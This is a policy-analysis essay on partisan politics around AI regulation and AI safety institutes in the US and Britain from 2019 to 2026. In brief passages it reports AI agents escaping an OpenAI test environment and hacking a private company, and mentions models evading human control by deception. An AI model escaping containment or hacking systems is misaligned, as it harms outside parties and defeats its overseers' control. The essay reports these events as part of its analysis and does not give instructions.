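Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions about AI. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But the sample included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap on the first question would have needed to be roughly 18 points to be statistically significant. The survey may have missed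 a smaller difference.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of building government capacity and expertise in AI. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred that governments monitor AI and offer incentives without binding rules.

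The researchers also found 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most set up a commission, promoted education or gave an agency new duties. Six imposed new rules, and the researchers traced five of them through hearings, speeches and votes.

| Law | Main subject of debate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores before trial | Racial bias, then transparency | Almost no opposition |
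| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, reports on applicants' race | Burden on small businesses | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Accuracy, bias and police use | Republicans divided |

### Four partisan triggers

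AI bills became partisan partly because of how their sponsors defined the problem. Legislators of both parties worried about privacy and about software whose workings nobody could inspect. They divided over racial bias because the parties already had fixed positions on race.

The choice of policy tool can also divide legislators. A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess a video interview, and it passed easily. Two years later, legislators proposed making employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The state would only collect the data, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the bill.

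Who testifies also matters. Republicans in the survey gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies, and less to those of academics in general. But members of both parties, on average, ranked academics second among seven groups worth hearing on AI's ethical and social implications.

Finally, a bill draws the supporters and opponents already active in the policy field where its sponsors place it. Among the Democrats, 51 percent thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. On self-driving cars, the figures were 28 and 31 percent. Since AI has uses in nearly every field, sponsors have some choice of where to place a bill. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a favorable field "subsystem shopping".

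### Idaho

Some American courts use software to score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 Greg Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored a bill that initially required these tools to be free of bias, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*.

At a House committee hearing, supporters warned that the scores could bring racial bias into decisions about release. One representative denied any such bias. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defense lawyers, also opposed the bill, but he said that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money and that the bill would delay a reform that might help them. The argument therefore didn't follow the usual party lines even at the start.

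Chaney answered that he was mainly concerned that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave each factor. The committee narrowly approved the bill, and he then moved to replace its text with a version that no longer required anyone to show that a tool was unbiased. The new text, in the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), begins by requiring all such tools to be "transparent". It opened their records to public inspection and testing and stopped developers from withholding them as trade secrets, according to MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*.

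The vote was nearly unanimous, though Jacobson and colleagues describe it as unanimous. LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019) records that the House first passed the bill 66 to 2, the Senate then approved it 33 to 0, and the House passed it again 60 to 0.

Idaho's House Bill 118, on pretrial risk assessment algorithms, appealed to very different groups. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, backed the bill because it believed the tools kept racial bias in the justice system (ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019)). The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, rated it favorably for giving the public more access to information (Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019)). An ACLU witness also told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. This example interested some who had opposed the bill and helped supporters present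 the subject as government use of technology instead of criminal justice.

Bail insurers also had a commercial interest in the bill. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for them, helped draft and amend it. His members lose business when courts release people without bail, which the risk scores make easier. Jacobson and colleagues point out that an established industry threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to regulate it.

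Chaney's change of emphasis resembles the redescriptions Tetlock studied and the blander titles NIH grant holders chose after 2003. Most of those grant holders said they kept doing the same work, but Idaho's legislators gave up part of the bill. The remaining part is still useful because a defense lawyer can examine the records for bias, but the law leaves that to outsiders.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2021 insurance bill aimed to stop insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminated. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations testified for it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes. No academics testified. Legislators argued about whether insurance prices were racially discriminatory and whether regulation or the market should correct them. LegiScan's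 *CO SB169* (2021) lists 25 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. The bill passed the House 41 to 23 and the Senate, in its final vote, 19 to 13.

The following year's facial recognition bill proposed limiting the technology's use by state agencies and the police, and banning it in public schools until 2025. The Senate approved the bill 27 to 7 in March (Colorado Politics, *State Senate approves restricting facial recognition technology in Colorado*, 2022). The House later voted to loosen the limits (Colorado Politics, *Lawmakers to debate limiting the use of facial recognition technology in Colorado*, 2022), and the two chambers negotiated a compromise. In the final Senate vote, all 21 Democrats voted yes and the 14 Republicans split evenly (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2022). The compromise probably doesn't explain the Republican support, because the Senate had passed its stricter version by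 almost the same margin.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest several explanations. All six academics who testified supported the bill. The only opponents to testify were a security industry association and Clearview AI, a young facial-recognition company with little lobbying experience. The police, who would have been natural allies of the industry, were divided. The sponsors had also covered policing and schools in the same bill, which made it look less like another fight over criminal justice.

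All of this may have helped, but the two bills also differed in a simpler way. The insurance bill regulated private companies, while the other mainly restricted the government. A Republican who dislikes both business regulation and state surveillance could vote against the first and for the second, whatever professors said. Two bills are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

### Whether conflict grew over time

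Colorado's party-line vote came before its mixed one, so its votes do not show growing conflict. Illinois is the only state of the three where a second law on the same subject divided legislators more than the first. Even there, Republican Representative Wheeler defended the 2021 reporting rule as a modest way of "dipping our toe in the water". These laws are better evidence that conflict depends on a bill's contents than that it grew between 2019 and 2022.

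Jacobson and colleagues argue that since 2022, AI companies have learned to lobby, legislators have moved from notices to stronger rules, and the parties have begun to treat AI as part of older disputes. This is plausible, but they studied no state laws after 2022 and rely on later opinion surveys and changes in federal policy.

Their idea of "pseudo-consensus" explains how cooperation could fade without anybody changing their mind. A Republican might accept a notice requirement because it costs employers little and implies that using AI in hiring is legitimate, while a Democrat might accept it as a first step toward a stronger rule. They would agree until somebody proposed the stronger rule. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried at the time that notification alone might fail to address discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

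The researchers also looked only at laws that passed, so their cases leave out bills that died in party fights and bills that legislators thought too risky to introduce. Those unintroduced bills are where one would look for nondecisions. Everything they studied happened before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey asked about AI in policing, weapons, cars, recommendations and the automation of work, but not about advanced AI. The mechanism the study describes might apply to advanced AI, but the study offers no direct evidence that it does.

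### An experiment with political statements

Politicians might avoid AI because raising it wins them nothing. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a politician does raise it, using a preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician, except for about 3,300 people who read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Everyone could then say whether they would sign one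 of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

Of the people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But willingness to sign fell by about 3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.5 after the balanced one, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on it.

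The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is therefore somewhat too strong. A politician who wanted to rouse people against AI would presumably use the pessimistic message, and the experiment gives little reason to think this would either backfire or work. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic and balanced statements also shifted support toward the balanced petition, which made opinion somewhat less polarized. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party looking for a divisive issue has little to gain from AI.

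People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, so some may have been tired when they reached the petitions. But readers of the pessimistic statement had to do the same, and their willingness didn't clearly fall, which fatigue can't easily explain. Real politicization usually involves party labels and opposing arguments, which the statements lacked, and it lasts longer than it takes to read three paragraphs. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The study is a discussion paper and has not been peer-reviewed.

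If Battiston and colleagues are right about politicians' motives, politicians in 2024 saw AI's effect on jobs as a low priority rather than an off-limits topic.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

National politicians have since begun to talk more about AI. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for speeches that mentioned AI or automation, then used a language model to pick out those about work and classify what the speakers said. The model's judgments on whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's in about 98 percent of a test sample.

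The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. Among these, the share that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 percent, but speeches that covered both AI and work were still only about 0.6 percent of all speeches in 2026.

Parties raised the subject about equally often but described it very differently. Radical-left parties presented AI as a threat in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view of its effect on work. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent of theirs. Social democrats presented it as a threat about as often as an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research has linked exposure to automation with support for such parties.

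Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 percent were for investment and wider adoption, 22 percent for regulation or restriction, 21 percent for training and only 2 percent for compensating workers. Governing parties were more favorable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology and country.

The study covers what politicians in national parliaments say about jobs, so it can't show how state legislators vote or how parties would respond to a warning about losing control of advanced AI. But it shows that parliaments talked about AI more while left and right disagreed sharply about it, so the division has not stopped them from discussing it.

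### Polarization and silence

A polarized topic isn't necessarily off-limits to officials. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on earlier research that treats polarization as one of three conditions for an issue to become politicized, along with heavy news coverage and a public that thinks the issue matters. In the paper's sample of American news articles from 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning outlets about its social, economic and environmental harms. Both sides can therefore discuss AI constantly but seldom discuss the same danger.

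Colorado's insurance bill was polarized, but the subject was not off-limits. Dozens of people argued over the bill in public, legislators voted, and insurers got new rules. Idaho's lawmakers reached near-unanimity partly by setting aside the question of whether risk scores were biased, though they discussed it first. Counting bipartisan votes would misleadingly make Idaho's debate look healthier than Colorado's.

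Polarization can still lead to silence. Colorado's Democrats had enough votes to pass the insurance bill alone, but in a state where each party controlled one chamber, the same bill would probably have failed. After a few such failures, sponsors might stop trying. Agency staff also have reason to be cautious if control of the government changes every few years, because a new administration may cancel work that it associates with its opponents. The 31-point gap over government expertise could contribute to silence less visibly, since an agency without people who understand AI may not know what it should discuss.

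## AI safety in American and British government, 2023–2026

Britain and the United States both set up institutes in late 2023 to give their governments staff who could test advanced AI. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names, and both had dropped the word by June 2025. AI safety means work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. If only the word had become awkward, we would expect the work to have continued under other names, as most of the research on the 2003 list of NIH grants did. If officials were avoiding the topic itself, we would expect them to have also stopped testing models and refused companies' offers of access to them.

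### The question at the White House

In late March 2023 Elon Musk and hundreds of other people called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied that a pause like this was far too little. He thought a superhumanly smart AI built under anything like the circumstances of the time would most likely kill everyone.

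Fox News reporter Peter Doocy put this prediction to President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, at a briefing on March 30. The transcript in Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* marks laughter as soon as he said "literally everyone on earth will die". He asked her whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed and told him his delivery was "quite something", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

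The exchange is weak evidence that extinction was an off-limits subject, since Jean-Pierre was laughing at least partly at Doocy's manner. Officials were willing to discuss AI, and the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" the previous October. But as in Bostrom's day, they mostly left out the part that sounded like science fiction. Ridicule could still have led officials who doubted the risk to avoid the subject, because anyone in government who raised it that spring could expect to be laughed at too.

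### The summit, the order and the institutes

At the end of May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech and said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases people might lose control of AI completely. There had been no election in between, so it seems that officials who had disbelieved the idea changed their minds, or at least how they talked about it, once prestigious scientists took it seriously, roughly as Bostrom had predicted.

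On October 30 Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the government their safety tests of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, a threshold that no released model was then known to have crossed. The order listed several dangers, including a model that could evade human control by deception. It did not require the government to test these models itself, and Axios later corrected its article *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* on this point.

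Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain turned a task force it had given £100 million into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. The American institute started with $10 million and could not compel a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. Late that year the American and British institutes jointly tested one model from each company.

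Officials in both countries were studying, funding and discussing AI safety, but in the United States the topic had become associated with one party. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The word "safety" had critics in both parties. Axios reported in February 2025 that some Democrats and Republicans had already backed a bill to rename the US AI Safety Institute, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, planned to reintroduce one. He wanted to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

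### Washington in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" (quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump described Biden's order as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

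The revocation changed much more than wording, because companies no longer had to report their tests. But the decision was made openly and announced in advance, with a stated reason that opponents could attack. By the criteria set out at the start, it was a refusal on the merits, whether or not the reason was a good one.

Vice President JD Vance explained the reasons at greater length in February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The French hosts had already replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said. He warned that excessive regulation might kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush their competitors.

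Several events in the following weeks look more like avoidance. The administration had not invited the institute's staff to Paris, and its plans for mass dismissals threatened many of their jobs. Axios cautioned that most of them were on probation because the institute was new, so they may have been the easiest people to fire. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left. Axios also asked the offices of four senators who had led a bipartisan effort on AI policy about the renaming bill, and all four declined to comment. A former senior official in the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, described the administration as "allergic" to the word "safety" and feared it would lose sight of what the most powerful models could do.

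In March *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of partners, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The new agreement also left out earlier language about tracing the origin of AI-generated content. A researcher who discussed the change with the magazine asked to remain anonymous.

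The word "safety" became off-limits in American politics partly because it covered both preventing disasters and efforts to keep chatbots from producing biased or false statements. Republicans widely regarded those efforts as censorship, and officials who wanted to end them stopped using the word for either purpose.

When the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But his department told the center to keep testing models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In the trade-press report *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, Whitford (2025) judged that the work had not changed dramatically. She attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety", which they equated with burdensome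 regulation.

### Britain drops the word too

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. The government also said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Those statements are not quite consistent, but bias had been a small part of the institute's work.

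British ministers faced no party fight over AI safety at home. The timing suggests they were thinking of Washington, where officials welcomed the word "security". *The Guardian* reported later that month that the government had also delayed a promised AI bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. If that is right, Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions applied across a border, since British officials delayed a bill in case American officials disliked it.

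### Before and after the new names

Whitford wrote the day after the American renaming, before anyone could know what the center would do. The later record mostly supports her.

| | Before the new name | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| American agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, then Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| American tests | New models from OpenAI and Anthropic | American models, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's |
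| British agreements | Voluntary access to leading companies' models | Continued access, with written partnerships |
| British tests | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, effects on society | Much the same, with more on crime and nothing on bias |

In a plan for AI published in July 2025, the White House asked for research on how to understand what happens inside models and how to control them, which most specialists would call AI safety. The same month the British institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In October the institute, which already had "security" in its name, took an interim director, Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

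Staffing is harder to compare. The British institute had about a hundred technical staff by early 2025, while the American one was always much smaller, so losing even a few people could have hurt it more than a change of name. The American center's choice of tests also shifted. Testing Chinese models was useful, but it also suited an administration that wanted to show they were inferior. The center found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

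State legislators were under more direct pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. By the following spring his officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on safety and transparency, according to Axios reporting cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Republicans who sponsored such bills now risked a quarrel with their own party's president. Others may have decided not to introduce one, but no count exists.

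### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a danger to national security. The White House opposed the company's plan to extend access to about 120 companies. In early May *The New York Times* reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release.

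Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, called this the revival of an idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. The new version was in one respect more intrusive than Biden's order, which had only asked companies for the results of their own tests. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that week to let the renamed American center examine their models early.

The American government was eager enough to use Anthropic's Mythos model that it worked around its own rules, whereas a government that regarded the topic as off-limits would have found a reason to decline. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and some officials were phasing out its models while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

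The return of testing fits disbelief in the risks better than fear of controversy, because officials changed course after a technical result and without any change of party. But Mythos may not have been the only cause. One of Axios's sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by government was under way before Mythos appeared. Another described unresolved tensions between economic advisers, who worried about delaying useful products, and security officials, who worried about a major cyberattack.

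The administration remained careful with its words. A June order, summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presented the matter as innovation and cyber defense. People outside the administration were less guarded. An advocacy group's newsletter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, described a May meeting of American and Chinese leaders in Beijing as a discussion of AI safety.

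Officials could treat Mythos as a weapon that the wrong people might get hold of. But the question of what AI might do on its own became harder to avoid in July, when OpenAI discovered that a group of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a test environment and hacked a private company.

### The "hoax" posts

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. That weekend the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Musk, who runs a rival company, called for the industry to slow down together.

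Trump responded on Monday, September 14, in a series of posts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He blamed a conspiracy that pleased only China, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

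On social media, Trump openly discussed the fear that AI could end humanity. Part of what he wrote was an argument that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and had used it to stop them from doing harm. But his officials now also knew that he considered the fear a fraud and some of the people spreading it traitors. A federal scientist with evidence about loss of control would have had good reason to describe it as something else, or to wait before reporting it. Whether anyone did so is unknown.

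Senators continued to discuss AI safety publicly. On the day of the posts, John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who led the Senate, said of the most advanced models that "Guardrails there make sense to me", as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*. He was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed putting independent government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch" for dangerous agents. Their bill was tougher than anything Biden had ordered, even though Obernolte had once tried to take "Safety" out of an institute's name.

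Senators still had not introduced the bill. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 Congress had little chance left of passing a law before the November elections. On September 29, their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. The calendar is a simpler explanation for at least part of the delay, since Congress seldom passes difficult legislation in the weeks before an election.

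Party rivalry had also slowed an earlier House bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the elections, while Republican leaders had doubts of their own. The Democrats were bargaining over who would get credit for a law and were not afraid to discuss one.

### Effective altruism as a label

On the day of the "hoax" posts, the Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it published. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the world's most serious dangers, and donors connected with the movement have paid for much of the research on AI safety. People in AI policy understood the reference, though few voters would have.

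The label was already in use in elections. In November 2025 the political fund Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law requiring large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The fund was backed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In an advertisement, the fund said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

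David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first adviser in charge of AI, claimed more broadly that a "doomer industrial complex" frightened the public to get rules that favored it.

Opponents are entitled to ask who funds a campaign, and the funding they point to exists. But the label also has the effect Morris's model would predict: when an official warns about AI, listeners suspect that the official belongs to a particular group. The label is useless against someone like Thune, whom nobody would mistake for a member, but more effective against an agency scientist who once accepted a grant from a foundation linked to that group.

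### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, two weeks after the posts, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment, and making sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
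- a committee of independent board members to oversee all this.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they should test (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company can choose who examines it and, within limits, what they look for.

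The accord is striking evidence about taboos, though, because it uses the words "safety" and "alignment" and its signatories accept that models may do harmful things nobody intended. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, even says that it may make sense to turn these steps into laws later. Trump signed it without withdrawing his claim that an AI takeover was a hoax, although the document made sense only if somebody needed to keep AI systems under control.

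The same day, Trump also made the term "Artificial Intelligence" off-limits. His executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead and not to "acknowledge" the old term wherever the law allowed. Trump said the technology was "not artificial" but "very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made it sound fake.

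Six years earlier, Bostrom and his colleagues had introduced superintelligence to policy scholars as a controversial and speculative prospect. The order required every federal agency to use the term for everything the law defines as artificial intelligence, including ordinary software. An official who wants to write about AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work now needs another name for it. This is more a nuisance than a prohibition. The order also asked for a new legal definition within 60 days, which could restore the distinction between such AI and ordinary software.

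On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first stated task was to make sure the country "continues to lead the World" (ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). But Clayton also had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The force's charter covers how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and how it could respond better under existing powers (Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*).

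Bostrom had found the intelligence agencies inattentive in 2014, but their chief, Clayton, now led a task force named after superintelligence. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, Clayton saw AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and thought this was a reason to deal with it.

### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

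In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two subjects, and people angry that a data center has raised their electricity bills may have no view on whether advanced AI could escape human control. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

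The campaign also tested whether money could frighten politicians away from AI safety. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes a critic of the industry who told *Wired* that Leading the Future had tried to intimidate lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out". Bores lost a Democratic primary in June after the fund spent $8 million against him, even though Public First, a rival fund supported by Anthropic and other advocates of regulation, spent $15 million to help him. Yet Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found candidates who favored safety rules "far from silenced" after that month's primaries. In November voters elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had also written state AI laws.

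NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These counts are less informative than they look, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI, and its bigger gambles mostly failed. The group was punishing legislators for taking one side of a public argument, which is ordinary politics. Its spending is not evidence that AI had become an off-limits topic, because legislators kept raising the subject and introduced more bills than before.

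The word "safety" returned to Congress that month, when House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It had more than two dozen members and three leaders, including Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Senator Ted Cruz, another Texas Republican, hoped that the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He opposed a proposal by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, for a special Senate committee on AI, which would take the subject away from the committee Cruz chaired. Some incoming Democratic chairmen in the House disliked a similar idea for the same reason. Their efforts to keep control of AI policy suggest that they did not consider the subject politically dangerous.

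The partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues found in state AI bills may matter more from January. Trahan was rewriting her joint bill with Obernolte to add safety-incident reporting and rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was prepared to go ahead without him. In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* still predicted a difficult fight, because Trump opposes anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

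### Explanations for official reluctance

Critics on the left and right tend to blame industry influence, which explains the hostility to state laws better than it explains why Trump told AI companies that their own fears were a hoax. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies called Sacks, Trump's main adviser on AI, "a representative of Big Tech" whose interests conflicted with those of Trump's voters. Sacks did come from the industry, and investors paid for campaigns against regulation. But Anthropic funded the other side, and when the heads of three leading companies asked in September for a slower pace, Trump refused them too.

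Competition with China is the reason the administration gives most often. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in September, and Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high." Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. This is a serious objection to a pause that only one country observes, but a poor reason to avoid studying the danger. A government does not fall behind China by testing a model or writing a report, and under Trump the American government eventually did both. Competition with China also does not explain why NIST deleted a phrase from a list of skills.

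Some of the resistance is principled, though its arguments may be wrong. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* accepts that advanced AI carries risks but warns that any president with the power to shut down a model might use it against companies whose output he dislikes. It says the White House has already applied its own model evaluations arbitrarily. It would let the government act only when a danger passes a clear threshold, such as the one Anthropic drafted of serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Sacks argued that companies need no new regulator because they can slow down on their own and courts can already hold them liable for the damage their products do.

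Officials may also have sincerely doubted the danger. Vance and Sacks said that people were exaggerating it, and nothing in their conduct in 2025 suggests they privately believed otherwise. Doubt would also explain why officials returned to testing once they saw in Mythos a danger they could recognize. They continued to doubt the larger claim that AI might escape human control, as do many computer scientists. But when Trump called it a hoax, he implied that researchers knew the claim was false, and he offered no evidence that they did.

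Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, warned of something like this in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought most doubt about superintelligence at the time was honest, but he noted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had promoted doubt about the harm their products did. He expected AI companies to have the same motive if regulation threatened their profits. He was right that doubt would become political, but partly wrong about who would use it. In September 2026 the loudest doubter was the president, and several of the companies Baum had worried about were issuing the warnings, although their investors fit his prediction better.

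Officials' motives are hard to separate because doubting the danger, wanting to beat China and listening to investors all lead to much the same actions. Clayton's report, due around the start of February 2027, may help to distinguish them. If his staff are free to follow the evidence, they should discuss the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and say how likely something worse is, even if they conclude it is unlikely. Honest doubt would be a much weaker explanation for a report on risks that left out loss of control altogether.

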